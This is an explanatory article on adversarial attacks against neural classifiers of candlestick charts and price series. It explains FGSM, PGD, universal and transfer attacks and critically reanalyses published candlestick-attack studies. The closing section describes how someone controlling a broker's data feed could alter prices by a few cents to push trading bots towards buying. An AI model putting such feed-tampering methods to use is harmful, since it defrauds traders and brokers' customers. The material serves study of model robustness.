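# Adversarial robustness of neural classifiers for financial charts and price series

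## Price charts, neural classifiers and adversarial examples

Adversarial robustness is a trained model's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone makes small, deliberately chosen changes to its input. Most of the research concerns photographs, where a change too faint for a person to notice can make a network mislabel an image it had labeled correctly. The same problem arises for neural networks that identify the shapes traders look for in price charts or predict whether a price will rise or fall. Their input is a record of past trading, which anyone with money can add to by trading, and some traders would gain from a wrong answer.

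Researchers disagree about what the fragility of such networks means. Some see it as a security vulnerability, some use it to test what a model has learned, and some regard it as a fault that training can repair. Others think it distracts from more basic weaknesses, such as the weak predictive power of many of these models.

### Three ways to feed prices to a network

Market data usually list the open, high, low and close prices (OHLC) of each period, which may be a minute, a day or a month. OHLCV data add the traded volume. A candlestick shows the four prices of one period. Its body is a rectangle that runs from the open to the close, and thin lines called shadows run from the body up to the high and down to the low. A day that opens at 100, trades between 98 and 105 and closes at 103 has a body three units tall with a shadow of two units at each end. The body's colour shows whether the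 close was above the open (a rise) or below it (a fall). The older convention uses white for a rise and black for a fall, while Chinese charts use red for a rise and green for a fall.

The simplest input for a network is the raw series, a table with one row per period. Another is a rendered chart, a low-resolution version of the picture a trader would look at. In *Do Candlestick Charts Suffice?*, Liu and Zheng (2026) prepared both from the same 20-day windows of 1,707 Chinese stocks. The numerical version had 80 numbers, four prices for each day, rescaled together so that the window's lowest low became 0 and its highest high became 1. The chart was a grey image 61 pixels high and 60 wide, with three columns of pixels per day.

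That resolution is coarse. If a stock moved within a 12 per cent range over the window, one pixel of height represents about 0.2 per cent of price, so many smaller price changes don't alter the drawing. However, someone who edits the image directly can shade a pixel in ways that no price could produce.

The third input is a square image called a Gramian Angular Field (GAF). Wang and Oates (2015) devised it in *Imaging Time-Series to Improve Classification and Imputation* so that vision networks could work on any series of numbers, such as the closing prices 100, 104 and 102.

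1. Rescale them so that the smallest is 0 and the largest is 1. This gives 0, 1 and 0.5.
2. Take the arccosine of each, which turns it into an angle: 90°, 0° and 60°.
3. For every pair of days, add the two angles and take the cosine. The result is the brightness of one pixel.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | −1 | 0 | −0.87 |
| Day 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Day 3 | −0.87 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

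Time runs from the top left to the bottom right, and each pixel off the diagonal combines two different days. The diagonal pairs each day with itself, which is enough to recover the rescaled values 0, 1 and 0.5 but not the original prices of 100, 104 and 102, because the first step removed the price level and the size of the move.

Wang and Oates also allowed rescaling to the interval from −1 to 1, but the original series then can't be uniquely recovered from the picture. With summed angles, a series and its upside-down copy, such as a rally and its mirror-image slump, produce the same picture. *Deep Learning Forecasting of the U.S. Aggregate Bond Index* (2026) still uses this wider interval for bond-index data.

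Two more properties matter to anyone who wants to alter such an image. First, a single price affects many pixels. Raising the last close from 102 to 103, for example, changes five of the nine. Second, changing one day's price can change another day's pixels. If the middle close rises from 104 to 108, its own diagonal pixel stays at 1 because it is still the maximum, but the pixels of day 3 change.

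Zhang, Zhao and Lin (2023), in *Interpretable image-based deep learning for price trend prediction in ETF markets*, compared GAF images, candlestick charts and raw series on the same exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of shares that trade like a single share. They rescaled the open, high, low, close and volume series separately and made one GAF image from each. Separate rescaling erases whether a day's close lay above its open, which a candlestick's colour records, so their description of the conversion as free of information loss holds only for each rescaled series. The loss did not hurt accuracy much in their test. On a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of US shares, their network predicted the next day's direction correctly 56.7 per cent of the time from GAF images, 57.3 per cent from candlestick charts and 52.0 per cent from the raw series.

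### Pattern labels and outcome labels

Chart classifiers learn from examples with one of two kinds of label. A pattern label is determined by the shape of the input. The "Morning Star" pattern, for example, is a falling trend followed by a long black bar, a small bar and a long white bar, and a person with a rulebook can check the chart for it. An outcome label depends on what the price does afterwards, so it cannot be determined from the chart alone. Liu and Zheng, for example, label a window 1 if the close five trading days later is higher than the last close in the window, and 0 otherwise.

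*Encoding Candlesticks as Images for Pattern Classification Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Chen and Tsai, 2019; journal version 2020) presents a classifier for eight candlestick patterns from a trading textbook. Traders take all eight as signs that a trend is about to reverse.

| Pattern | Trend before it | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Morning Star | falling | long black bar, small bar, long white bar |
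| Evening Star | rising | long white bar, small bar, long black bar |
| Bullish Engulfing | falling | white body that covers the black body before it |
| Bearish Engulfing | rising | black body that covers the white body before it |
| Hammer | falling | small body, long lower shadow |
| Hanging Man | rising | small body, long lower shadow |
| Inverted Hammer | falling | small body, long upper shadow |
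| Shooting Star | rising | small body, long upper shadow |

A Hammer and a Hanging Man have the same shape and differ only in the trend that precedes them. A ninth class, numbered 0, covers everything else. The table follows ordinary usage, but the text of Chen and Tsai lists Shooting Star among the signals of a rise and Inverted Hammer among the signals of a fall.

Chen and Tsai used a rule-based program to label the examples. It fitted a line through seven closing prices and counted a trend only if the slope was steeper than the 70th percentile of 50 slopes collected from other windows. The label therefore depends on a threshold, and partly on prices outside the window that the network receives. The textbook rules yielded few real examples, so Chen and Tsai also loosened some of those rules for real data.

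The network is small. Its input is ten bars of data, encoded as four GAF images of 10 by 10 pixels. Two convolutional layers, which slide small filters across an image to pick out local features, feed one ordinary layer of 128 units. Images made from the open, high, low and close look much alike because the four prices move together. Chen and Tsai kept the close but replaced the open, high and low with the two shadow lengths and the body, which raised accuracy on simulated data from 88.8 to 92.4 per cent. On one-minute prices of the euro against the dollar, the network reached 90.7 per cent with 1,000 training windows. The test set held 350 windows, so chance alone could move that figure by about three points either way.

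Outcome models have drawn more attention from finance. Jiang, Kelly and Xiu (2020), in *(Re-)Imag(in)ing Price Trends*, trained convolutional networks on chart images to predict returns and found that the patterns learned from US stocks worked equally well abroad. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Price Charts Rhyme*, used a vision network to find the 1,000 past charts most similar to today's and averaged the returns that followed them. Their strategy had a Sharpe ratio (average return in excess of cash divided by its variability) of 6.37 over 2001–2025, compared with 4.46 for the chart network of Jiang and colleagues, before trading costs and with every stock weighted equally. With more weight on larger companies, the ratios fell to 2.38 and 1.82. Chen, Liu and colleagues also found that the older network relies mostly on the last few trading days of the chart, so a change to those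 days should affect its output more than the same change three weeks earlier.

### Scoring a model that is barely better than chance

Accuracies of 90 per cent and 57 per cent come from different kinds of task, and accuracy can easily mislead when applied to outcome labels. One of the comparison models that Zhang and colleagues ran on candlestick images predicted "up" for every day of the S&P 500 test. It scored 56.5 per cent because about that share of days were up days. Their own network scored 57.3 per cent, which looks hardly any better.

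The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) corrects for this. Suppose a model makes 100 predictions:

| | Model outputs "up" | Model outputs "down" |
|---|---|---|
| Price rose | 45 (true positives, TP) | 15 (false negatives, FN) |
| Price fell | 20 (false positives, FP) | 20 (true negatives, TN) |

The formula is

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

Here the MCC is (45 × 20 − 20 × 15) / √(65 × 60 × 40 × 35), or 600 / 2,337, which is about 0.26. The accuracy is 65 per cent. A model that always outputs "up" on the same days would have an accuracy of 60 per cent, but TN and FN would both be zero, making the fraction zero over zero, for which the MCC is set to 0 by convention. The scale runs from −1 (always wrong) through 0 (chance) to 1 (always right). The rates that Zhang and colleagues published for their candlestick network on the S&P 500 fund give an MCC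 of roughly 0.10, so the network picked up a little information that the always-up model did not.

### How an attack finds its direction

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. The change is called the perturbation, and the largest change allowed is the budget. The budget needs a unit, such as grey levels, per cent of price or dollar value of orders.

The attacker adapts a calculation used to train the network. During training, a program measures the network's error on each example, called the loss, and computes how fast the loss would change if each weight in the network moved a little. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. The attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and computes how fast the loss would change if each number in the *input* moved a little. This list of rates is the gradient with respect to the input. Slightly raising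 a number with a positive rate, or lowering one with a negative rate, increases the loss.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original input, y its correct label, θ the network's weights and L the loss. The symbol ∇ₓL is the gradient just described, and "sign" keeps only the plus or minus of each entry. The budget ε is the most that any single number may change. Since this limit applies to each number separately, every number moves by the full ε in the direction that increases the loss.

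A toy model takes yesterday's return x₁ and today's return x₂, both in per cent, and computes the score 2x₁ − 3x₂. A positive score means "up". In this example, the returns are 0.5 and 0.3, and the correct label is "up".

- The score is 1.0 − 0.9 = 0.1, so the model outputs "up".
- To increase the error the attacker must lower the score. The gradient of the usual loss points along (−2, +3), and its signs are (−1, +1).
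- With a budget of 0.05 percentage points, the new input is (0.45, 0.35).
- The new score is 0.90 − 1.05 = −0.15, and the model outputs "down".

There are four ways to move both returns by exactly 0.05, and only this one changes the class. Random noise of the same size would usually not have changed it. For a linear model such as this, FGSM finds the most damaging change within the budget.

The score fell by 0.05 × (2 + 3), the budget times the sum of the weights' absolute values, so the damage grows with the number of inputs. A 61-by-60 chart has 3,660 pixels. If all the weights were equally large, a push aligned with them would move the score by 3,660 times the product of the budget and one weight. A random push would typically move it by only about 60 times that product, because most of its effects cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable mainly because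 they behave too much like linear models, even though they are not linear overall. Later work has weakened this explanation. Common networks are piecewise linear, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an ordinary input and its FGSM version lie in different linear pieces, with more bends along the attack's path than along a random one, yet the attack still works.

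The bends do mean that one large step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the centre of their work, takes many small steps and computes a fresh gradient at each:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π[xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y))]

The step size α is usually smaller than the budget. Whenever a step leaves the allowed region, the projection Π moves the input back to the nearest point inside it. In the toy example with α = 0.02, each return is 0.02 from its starting value after one step and 0.04 after two. A third step would make the distance 0.06, so the projection cuts it back to 0.05. A single step equal to the budget gives FGSM again. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that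 no other attack using only gradients would do much better. Withstanding FGSM is therefore weak evidence that a model is robust if nobody has tried PGD on it.

### Chosen classes, fixed perturbations and hidden models

Both formulas push an input away from its correct class without targeting a particular wrong one. In a targeted attack, the attacker puts the desired label into the loss and changes the input to *lower* that loss. The two approaches are equivalent with two classes but differ greatly with the nine classes of Chen and Tsai, because a trader who wants others to buy needs the network to output a bullish pattern, and an incorrect bearish output would not help.

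FGSM and PGD also need the finished input before they can start, which is a problem in a market where the next bar has yet to form. A universal perturbation avoids this because it is one fixed change, computed in advance, that works on many unseen inputs. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, build one by going through a set of sample images. Whenever the current perturbation fails to change the network's output for an image, they find the smallest addition that would change it, add that to the perturbation, and shrink the total back within the budget. They repeat the pass until the perturbation works on a large enough share of the samples. Their measure, the "fooling ratio", counts every image on which the network's output changes, even if that output was wrong to begin with. This flip rate can differ from the share of inputs on which the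 output becomes wrong.

Everything so far assumes a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the network's weights and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack the attacker does not know the weights, but can exploit transfer, since perturbations built on one model often work against another model for the same task. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) describes the procedure. The attacker sends chosen inputs to the hidden model, trains a substitute on the labels it returns, uses the substitute's gradients to build adversarial examples, and submits those to the original. Against an outcome model even the queries may be unnecessary, since price histories are public and anyone can train a substitute on them. Transfer rates vary between types of model. In the paper's experiments on handwritten digits, a decision tree misclassified 87 per cent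 of the examples built on logistic regression, a simple linear model. A neural network misclassified at most 38 per cent of the examples built on any type of model tested, including neural networks.

All of these methods come from work on images between 2013 and 2018, and the figures from that time are now dated. The earliest attacks needed a long computation for every example, and researchers noticed at once that the same altered image often fooled several networks. FGSM greatly reduced the computation. With a budget of 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, Goodfellow and colleagues raised the error of a simple model that separates handwritten 3s from 7s from 1.6 to 99 per cent; a person can see a change that large but can still read the digits. The universal perturbations of 2016 changed each pixel by at most 10 of 255 brightness levels and changed the output on 78 to 94 per cent of unseen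 photographs, depending on the network. One of them, computed on a single network, changed more than half the outputs of each of five others. In the same year Papernot and colleagues used 800 queries apiece to make classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google misclassify 96 and 89 per cent of altered inputs, respectively. By 2017 networks that Mądry and colleagues had trained on PGD examples kept 89 per cent accuracy under attack on digits, but only 46 per cent on small colour photographs. The attacks also work on candlestick classifiers and on time series, where Ismail Fawaz (2020) studied them in *Deep Learning For Time Series Classification*.

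## Attack success class by class in candlestick classifiers

The researchers who built Chen and Tsai's candlestick classifier later attacked it and counted the successful attacks for each pattern. *Explainable Deep Convolutional Candlestick Learner* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2020) examined whether the network had learned the patterns as a trader sees them. A few months later, *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Convolutional Candlestick Learner* (Chen, Shur and colleagues, 2020), by the same four people, examined whether extra training would make the network more stable.

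Both studies used the same kind of data as Chen and Tsai, ten-bar windows of one-minute euro-dollar prices, in which the first seven bars show the trend and the last three show the pattern. Each study attacked 1,500 examples of each of eight patterns, 12,000 in all, but the two sets of patterns differ. The explanation study kept Chen and Tsai's list, along with class 0 for everything else, and its network reached 90.0 per cent accuracy. The training study doesn't mention a class 0, and it replaced the Hammer and the Hanging Man with the Bullish and Bearish Harami, in which a small body sits inside a long body of the opposite colour.

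Whether the network has a class 0 affects what a successful attack means, because any wrong class counts as a success. With a class 0, an attack may only remove a signal. Chen and Tsai had found that their network put too many charts from real prices in class 0, so a good share of the successful attacks in the explanation study probably ended there. Without a class 0, the network has to assign every chart to one of the eight patterns, so each successful attack replaces one signal with another, possibly a bullish one with a bearish one. Neither study published the classes in which the attacked charts ended up or attacked charts from class 0, so the results don't show how easily someone could get ordinary trading classified as a Morning Star.

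### A random walk along the diagonal

The local search attack is adapted from one that Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan published in 2017. It is a black-box attack that uses only the class the network outputs for each altered image, not gradients. In the explanation study, it works as follows.

1. Keep a copy of the chart's GAF image.
2. Multiply each of the ten diagonal pixels by its own random factor between 0.8 and 1.2.
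3. If a product would reach 0.5 or −0.5, or go beyond them, leave that pixel as it was.
4. Recover the ten rescaled prices from the diagonal and encode them again, so that the other 90 pixels fit the new prices.
5. Give the new image to the network. If the output class is wrong, stop and count a success.
6. Otherwise carry on from the altered image. After every ten rounds, return to the copy. Give up after 150 rounds.

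Step 4 is a sensible but partial precaution. It makes every altered image correspond to a series of numbers, but the network takes four such images at once, and the published steps describe how to treat only one. If the four images hold the open, high, low and close, those steps don't prevent the high from falling below the close.

The "local search" is effectively a random walk with fifteen fresh starts, because the program keeps every random change, whether or not it brought the network closer to an error, and starts the next round from there. An attacker who kept only the useful changes, or who followed the gradient, would presumably succeed more often within the same limits, so the published success rates probably understate what an attacker could achieve.

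Success rates also depend on how many rounds the attack runs, so a rate reported without that number is of little use. Suppose a chart has a 1 per cent chance of fooling the network in any one round, and the rounds are independent. The attack then has a 1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰, or 78 per cent, chance of succeeding within 150 rounds, and about a 40 per cent chance within 50.

The limit of plus or minus 20 per cent applies to each step, and the changes compound, so it is not a budget in the strict sense. Ten successive factors of 0.8 leave a pixel at 11 per cent of its original value. Most sequences change the pixel less than this, and the product of ten random factors lies between 0.65 and 1.35 about two-thirds of the time.

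The training study narrowed the factor to between 0.99 and 1.01 and returned to the copy after three rounds instead of ten. It also omitted the cap in step 3.

### How far one per cent moves a price

When prices are rescaled so that the window's lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1, a price x has a diagonal pixel value of 2x² − 1, and a pixel value d converts back to a price of √[(d + 1) / 2]. A price of 0.9 has a pixel value of 0.62. Multiplying that by 1.01 gives 0.6262, which raises the price to about 0.902. A price of about 0.707 has a pixel value of 0, so multiplying the pixel by any factor leaves the price unchanged.

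| Rescaled price | Diagonal pixel | Price after a factor of 0.99 | Price after a factor of 1.01 | One step in the ±20% version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0.071 | none exists | never moves |
| 0.1 | −0.98 | 0.122 | 0.071 | never moves |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.502 | 0.497 | rises to at most 0.548 |
| 0.707 | 0 | 0.707 | 0.707 | never moves |
| 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.898 | 0.902 | rarely moves, to about 0.865 |
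| 1 | 1 | 0.997 | none exists | never moves |

Changing a pixel by 1 per cent therefore doesn't change the price by 1 per cent. Multiplying a pixel by 0.99 raises the lowest price in the window by 7 per cent of the price range, but lowers the highest price by 0.25 per cent of that range. In a window that runs from 1.1000 to 1.1010 dollars per euro, the lowest price would rise by 0.00007 dollars and the highest would fall by 0.0000025. The formula changes lows 28 times as much as highs, which was presumably unintended.

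The cap in the ±20 per cent version works the other way. A pixel can move only if a factor of 0.8 or more brings it inside ±0.5, so it has to start inside ±0.625, which corresponds to a price between 0.43 and 0.90. Prices in the bottom 43 per cent and top tenth of the range therefore stay fixed. These include the lows that the ±1 per cent version moves most, so the two attacks can't be ranked by strength from their percentages alone.

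The two cells marked "none exists" reflect a gap in the published method. A factor above 1 pushes a pixel of 1 or −1 outside the range of the cosine, so no price corresponds to the result. Every rescaled series contains a 0 and a 1, and without the cap at least one of them goes out of bounds in three out of four first rounds. Any working program therefore has to handle out-of-range values. For example, pyts' *GramianAngularField*, a Python routine for making these images, accepts only values between −1 and 1 unless it rescales the series itself. Clipping the out-of-range pixels can only move the extremes inwards, whereas rescaling the series may shift every price in the window. The published steps are compatible with both, although they are different attacks.

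The changes look slight to an untrained eye. In *Data Augmentation for Deep Candlestick Learner*, Tsao, Chen and colleagues (2020) used the ±1 per cent version of the attack to generate extra charts, then tested them in an online game where players saw a real chart beside an artificial one and had to pick the real one. Against charts from the attack, players were right in 51.99 per cent of 2,364 answers. Guessing would give 50 per cent, with a margin of about two points either way, so they did barely better than chance, if at all. Against charts from a generative network, which learns to draw new examples of a class, they were right 56.63 per cent of the time. The players came from the general public, and Tsao and colleagues wanted to repeat the test with traders. The game also tested only whether a chart looked real, not whether it still showed its original pattern, such as an Evening Star.

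### Eight success rates and their missing names

The explanation study lists its results by label number, from 1 to 8, without matching the numbers to patterns. The numbers could follow the order in which the paper describes the eight patterns or the order that Chen and Tsai used.

| Label | Successes out of 1,500 | Success rate (%) | Pattern, in the study's own order | Pattern, in Chen and Tsai's order |
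|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 631 | 42.1 | Morning Star | Morning Star |
| 2 | 972 | 64.8 | Evening Star | Bullish Engulfing |
| 3 | 1,079 | 71.9 | Hammer | Hammer |
| 4 | 1,319 | 87.9 | Inverted Hammer | Shooting Star |
| 5 | 602 | 40.1 | Bullish Engulfing | Evening Star |
| 6 | 932 | 62.1 | Bearish Engulfing | Bearish Engulfing |
| 7 | 953 | 63.5 | Shooting Star | Hanging Man |
| 8 | 1,238 | 82.5 | Hanging Man | Inverted Hammer |

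The reported average success rate is 64.36 per cent. If we treat each class as 1,500 independent trials, the standard error of a success rate p is √[p(1 − p) / 1,500], which is at most 1.3 points. The 95 per cent margin is about two standard errors, or 1.6 to 2.5 points depending on the class. The rates range from 40 to 88 per cent, which is far more variation than chance would explain, so some patterns are easier to attack than others, at least in this network.

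The second order fits the numbers better. In Chen and Tsai's list, each of the first four patterns has its counterpart for the opposite trend four places later, such as Morning Star and Evening Star, the two Engulfings, or Hammer and Hanging Man. One would expect counterparts to be about equally fragile, and in the second order they are, with gaps of 2, 3, 8 and 5 points. In the first order, Morning Star and Evening Star would differ by 23 points and the two Engulfings by 22, for no obvious reason.

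If that guess is right, attacks succeed more often on the four patterns defined by one small body with a long shadow, averaging 76 per cent against 52 per cent for the Stars and Engulfings. That would make some sense, because these four come in pairs that share a shape and differ only in the preceding trend. But it is still a guess, and the two orders agree on only three labels (1, 3 and 6). For Shooting Stars, one order gives a success rate of 63.5 per cent and the other gives 87.9 per cent.

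It is even harder to tell which pattern each label stands for in the training study. Its success rates climb from label 1 to label 4 and again from label 5 to label 8, as in the explanation study, which suggests that the labels are arranged similarly. However, two of the patterns are new, and the description of another is muddled because it gives the Inverted Hammer a long lower shadow, which is the shape of an ordinary Hammer. Label 4 in the training study, the most fragile class in either study, cannot be named with certainty.

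### Training on attacks that failed

Chen and colleagues ran the ±1 per cent version of the attack on a trained network and kept the perturbed charts that the network still classified correctly, including the intermediate ones after one, two and three rounds. Adversarial training usually uses, by contrast, the inputs that fool the network, with the correct label attached. The researchers reasoned that a chart from a failed attack is more likely to obey the textbook rules for its pattern. On a one-minute chart, a small nudge can turn a white bar black, which would make the label wrong.

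The procedure yielded far more charts than needed, so they drew a random sample to make the merged training set half original ("clean") and half perturbed. They then trained 100 networks on the clean set and 100 on the merged set, with the same settings.

Average accuracy rose from 90.72 to 90.85 per cent. The paper describes this as a significant improvement, and it is statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.013. The reported figures imply a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.23 points for the gain. On a test set of 1,000 charts, a gain of 0.13 points is about one more chart classified correctly. The hundred repetitions only average out random variation between training runs, so they don't show whether the gain would carry over to other prices.

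The improvement could also come simply from having more training data. If all the clean examples stayed in, the merged set was twice as large, and networks often do slightly better with more data of any kind. Training a third group of networks on charts with the same random jitter, but without the filter for failed attacks, would have shown whether the attack contributed anything.

### Which classes improved

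The attack test used the most accurate network from each hundred, with accuracies of 91.74 and 91.78 per cent. The 95 per cent margins below are for the change, and are computed from the published counts as if the two sets of trials were independent.

| Label | Success rate, clean training (%) | Success rate, merged training (%) | Change (points) | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.7 | 32.1 | −1.5 | ±3.4 |
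| 2 | 63.5 | 61.2 | −2.3 | ±3.5 |
| 3 | 82.5 | 77.5 | −5.0 | ±2.9 |
| 4 | 93.9 | 94.7 | +0.8 | ±1.7 |
| 5 | 47.7 | 26.1 | −21.5 | ±3.4 |
| 6 | 69.8 | 59.6 | −10.2 | ±3.4 |
| 7 | 84.3 | 64.3 | −20.0 | ±3.0 |
| 8 | 91.7 | 85.5 | −6.1 | ±2.3 |
| Average | 70.9 | 62.6 | −8.2 | ±1.1 |

Chen and colleagues write that every label except 4 improved clearly. The counts support that for labels 3, 5, 6, 7 and 8, but the changes for labels 1 and 2 could be due to chance, as could the small rise for label 4. If they attacked the same charts in both tests, comparing the charts one by one might make these conclusions firmer, but that requires results for each chart, not just the totals.

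The improvement is also uneven across classes. The merged network withstood the attack on 988 more charts than the clean one, and 623 of those belong to labels 5 and 7. Labels 1 to 4 together account for only 120. It is unclear why training on evenly jittered charts from all eight classes should help labels 5 to 8 so much more than labels 1 to 4, and the paper doesn't discuss it.

The differences between these two networks may be due to chance. The margins in the table account for the random choice of test charts but not for randomness in training, because each column rests on a single network. Two networks trained on identical data from different random starting points can reach similar accuracy and still draw their class boundaries in different places. If the success rate for a class typically varied by ten points between training runs, the fall of 6 points for label 8 would mean nothing,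 and the fall of 21 points for label 5 would be suggestive at best. Nobody has measured that variation for these networks. The larger claim about stability rests on only two of the 200 trained networks available, although all 200 were used to establish a difference of 0.13 points in accuracy.

### What the percentages are percentages of

A success rate depends on which charts are counted, and that is uncertain here in ways that could change the result. First, neither study states whether it counted charts that the network had misclassified before the attack. An attack on such a chart will nearly always "succeed" in the first round. If the two networks in the training study misclassified about 8 per cent of the attacked charts from the start, and those charts counted, the success rates among the remaining ones would be 68.3 and 59.3 per cent instead of 70.9 and 62.6. The averages would change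 little, but the rate for a single class could change much more. If 15 per cent of the charts with label 5 were misclassified from the start, the 26 per cent success rate for that class after merged training would fall to 13.

A more serious doubt is whether the attacked charts were new to the networks. The training study describes 1,500 clean examples per pattern, and it also attacked 1,500 per pattern. Tsao and colleagues describe what looks like the same collection, with the same dates and the same eight patterns, as their training set. So the networks had probably trained on at least some of the attacked charts. In that case, the merged network had also trained on slightly jittered copies of those charts before the attack jittered them again. A lower attack success rate on those charts is much weaker evidence of stability than a lower rate on new ones would be. The explanation study set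 aside the prices from 2016 and 2017 for testing, but it doesn't state which period its attacked charts came from.

The training study gives a perturbation factor of 0.99 to 1.01 for producing training charts but none for the test that led to success rates of 70.88 and 62.64 per cent. That test may have used the same narrow factor or the ±20 per cent attack of the explanation study. The success rates can't show which, since the narrow version moves the lows a good deal and the wide one doesn't move them at all. The study also omits the number of rounds. There is no point in comparing the explanation study's 64 per cent with the training study's 71 per cent, because the patterns differ, class 0 may be absent from one of them, and the attack may not be the same.

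### What an average leaves out

The average attack success rate of 62.64 per cent does not describe any actual class. After merged training, the rates range from 26 to 95 per cent, and the gap between the best and worst classes has grown from 60 points to 69. The average improved, but the weakest class, label 4, did not. Someone who trades only on that pattern gained nothing from the extra training, and an attacker free to choose a pattern would choose that one.

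The average also gives every pattern the same weight, because the authors collected 1,500 examples of each, but the patterns don't occur equally often in markets. If the pattern behind label 4 made up half of all signals and the other seven shared the rest equally, the average attack success rates against the same networks would be 80.7 and 76.4 per cent, and the benefit of the training would fall from 8.2 points to 4.4.

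Differences between classes also affect average accuracy when there is no attack. Chen and Tsai's network was 92.4 per cent accurate on simulated prices overall but 95.43 per cent accurate on the eight real patterns alone, so class 0 lowered the average. Chen and Tsai considered this harmless as long as the network classified the patterns themselves correctly.

Researchers in image recognition have studied such gaps since about 2021. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained a network on PGD examples of small photographs in ten classes. Under attack, it recognised 67 per cent of the automobiles but only 17 per cent of the cats. On unaltered photographs, the figures were 93 and 65 per cent. They argued that adversarial training reduces accuracy most in classes that were already hard to recognise, and proposed giving those classes more weight or a larger perturbation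 during training. In *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, Amerehi and Healy (2025) also found that adversarial training can worsen the imbalance between classes, and reduced it by enriching the labels used in training.

The candlestick results look like a small case of the same thing, but Xu and colleagues could identify the class involved as cats. That let them ask what cats have in common with the classes the network confused them with, and the answer pointed towards a remedy. The equivalent for the candlestick networks would be a table with a row for each of the eight attacked patterns and a column for each pattern the network could output after the attack, plus a ninth column for class 0 in the explanation study. Producing it would only require rerunning the attack and saving the outputs.

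### High success as a good sign and as a bad one

The explanation study treats its 64 per cent as a good result. It argues that a trader reads the bars, which lie on the diagonal of the GAF image, so if altering the diagonal usually changes the network's output, the network must rely on the bars too. It gives two Morning Stars and two Evening Stars as examples. In the attacked Morning Stars, the eighth and tenth bars have shrunk until the pattern is no longer visible, and in the Evening Stars the middle bar has grown too large, so the network was arguably right to change its answer. The study concludes that the network perceives candlesticks much as a human trader does. An abstract for a talk at the open-source conference COSCUP repeats this conclusion almost word for word.

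The training study treats a high success rate as a defect. It equates a low rate with high stability and warns that an unstable network could cost a financial firm millions. It doesn't mention that the same researchers had recently taken the same kind of number as a sign of understanding. Wu and Chen (2020), a course handout from the end of that year in *Financial Vision*, lists adversarial attacks as a way to explain a network and adversarial samples as a way to generate more data, and it doesn't mention any tension either.

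Each reading of the success rate depends on whether the perturbation destroyed the pattern, because the network should change its answer only if it did. Neither study counted how many of its successful attacks destroyed the pattern. Both conclude that the network is trustworthy, the explanation study because the attack succeeded so often and the other because extra training lowered the average success rate from 70.88 to 62.64 per cent. By the explanation study's standard, that training made the network less like a human trader.

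## The view that altered market data can steer a trading model

The candlestick attacks altered finished images, and any wrong class counted as a success. Someone who wants to make money from a trading model has to prepare the attack before the prices to be altered exist, and profits only if the model produces the specific wrong output they have bet on. *When Bots Take Over the Stock Market* (Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues, 2020) presents an attack that deals with both problems, and its results are the best evidence for treating the fragility of these models as a security vulnerability.

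### An attacker inside the data feed

The victim is a trading bot that receives a share's price from a broker every minute, predicts whether the price will rise or fall over the next five minutes, and trades on the prediction. The attacker controls the price data the bot receives. The attacker could be an intruder on the connection between the broker and one bot, a dishonest broker, or someone who has broken into an honest broker's systems. In the last two cases, the altered prices reach every customer of that broker.

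Unlike manipulating the market itself, altering a data feed requires no orders, so the attacker risks no money on moving the price and leaves no suspicious orders in the exchange's records. The bot acts before anyone reviews its decision. Errors in fast market data are common, and Nehemya and colleagues argue that a change of a few cents would pass for an ordinary fluctuation. An attacker who holds a share can sell it at a better price while bots are buying it on a false signal.

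Nor does the attacker necessarily need the victim's model, since a perturbation built on a substitute may transfer.

### One pattern for every window

Nehemya and colleagues built a universal perturbation from old prices so that it could be applied to prices that don't exist yet. The perturbation also has to be targeted, because the correct label is what the price will do in the next five minutes, which the attacker doesn't know. Suppose the attacker wants the bot to buy, the price is about to rise, and the model outputs "up". Pushing the model away from the correct label would change the output to "down" and prevent the purchase. The perturbation therefore has to push every window towards "up", whatever the price does next.

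The attacker builds the pattern from past price windows much as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built theirs from photographs, and shrinks it to a size limit in the same way. Unlike their method, this one measures progress by the share of windows that the model classifies as "up". For each batch, the program adds the current pattern to the closing prices and calculates this share. If the share is below a chosen threshold, the program uses gradient steps to find the smallest additional change that would lift it above the threshold. The program stops once the pattern reaches the threshold on the whole collection.

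The size limit applies to the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Unlike the FGSM limit, which caps each number separately, it lets the attacker concentrate most of the allowed change in a few important minutes. The past windows include equal numbers of rises and falls, so the pattern can't reach a high threshold just by working on windows that the model already classified as "up".

A program summarizes the prices before they reach the networks. It divides each 25-minute window into five-minute blocks and computes each block's average closing price, standard deviation, and trend, which is the slope of a line fitted through the five closes. The network's input has 17 numbers: five logarithmic changes between successive averages, five standard deviations, five trends, and the minute and hour of the day.

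These features explain how a change of a few cents can matter. The prices below are made up.

| | Minute 1 | Minute 2 | Minute 3 | Minute 4 | Minute 5 | Trend per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True close ($) | 150.00 | 149.97 | 150.02 | 149.98 | 149.99 | −0.001 |
| Change ($) | −0.04 | −0.04 | 0 | +0.04 | +0.04 | |
| Altered close ($) | 149.96 | 149.93 | 150.02 | 150.02 | 150.03 | +0.023 |

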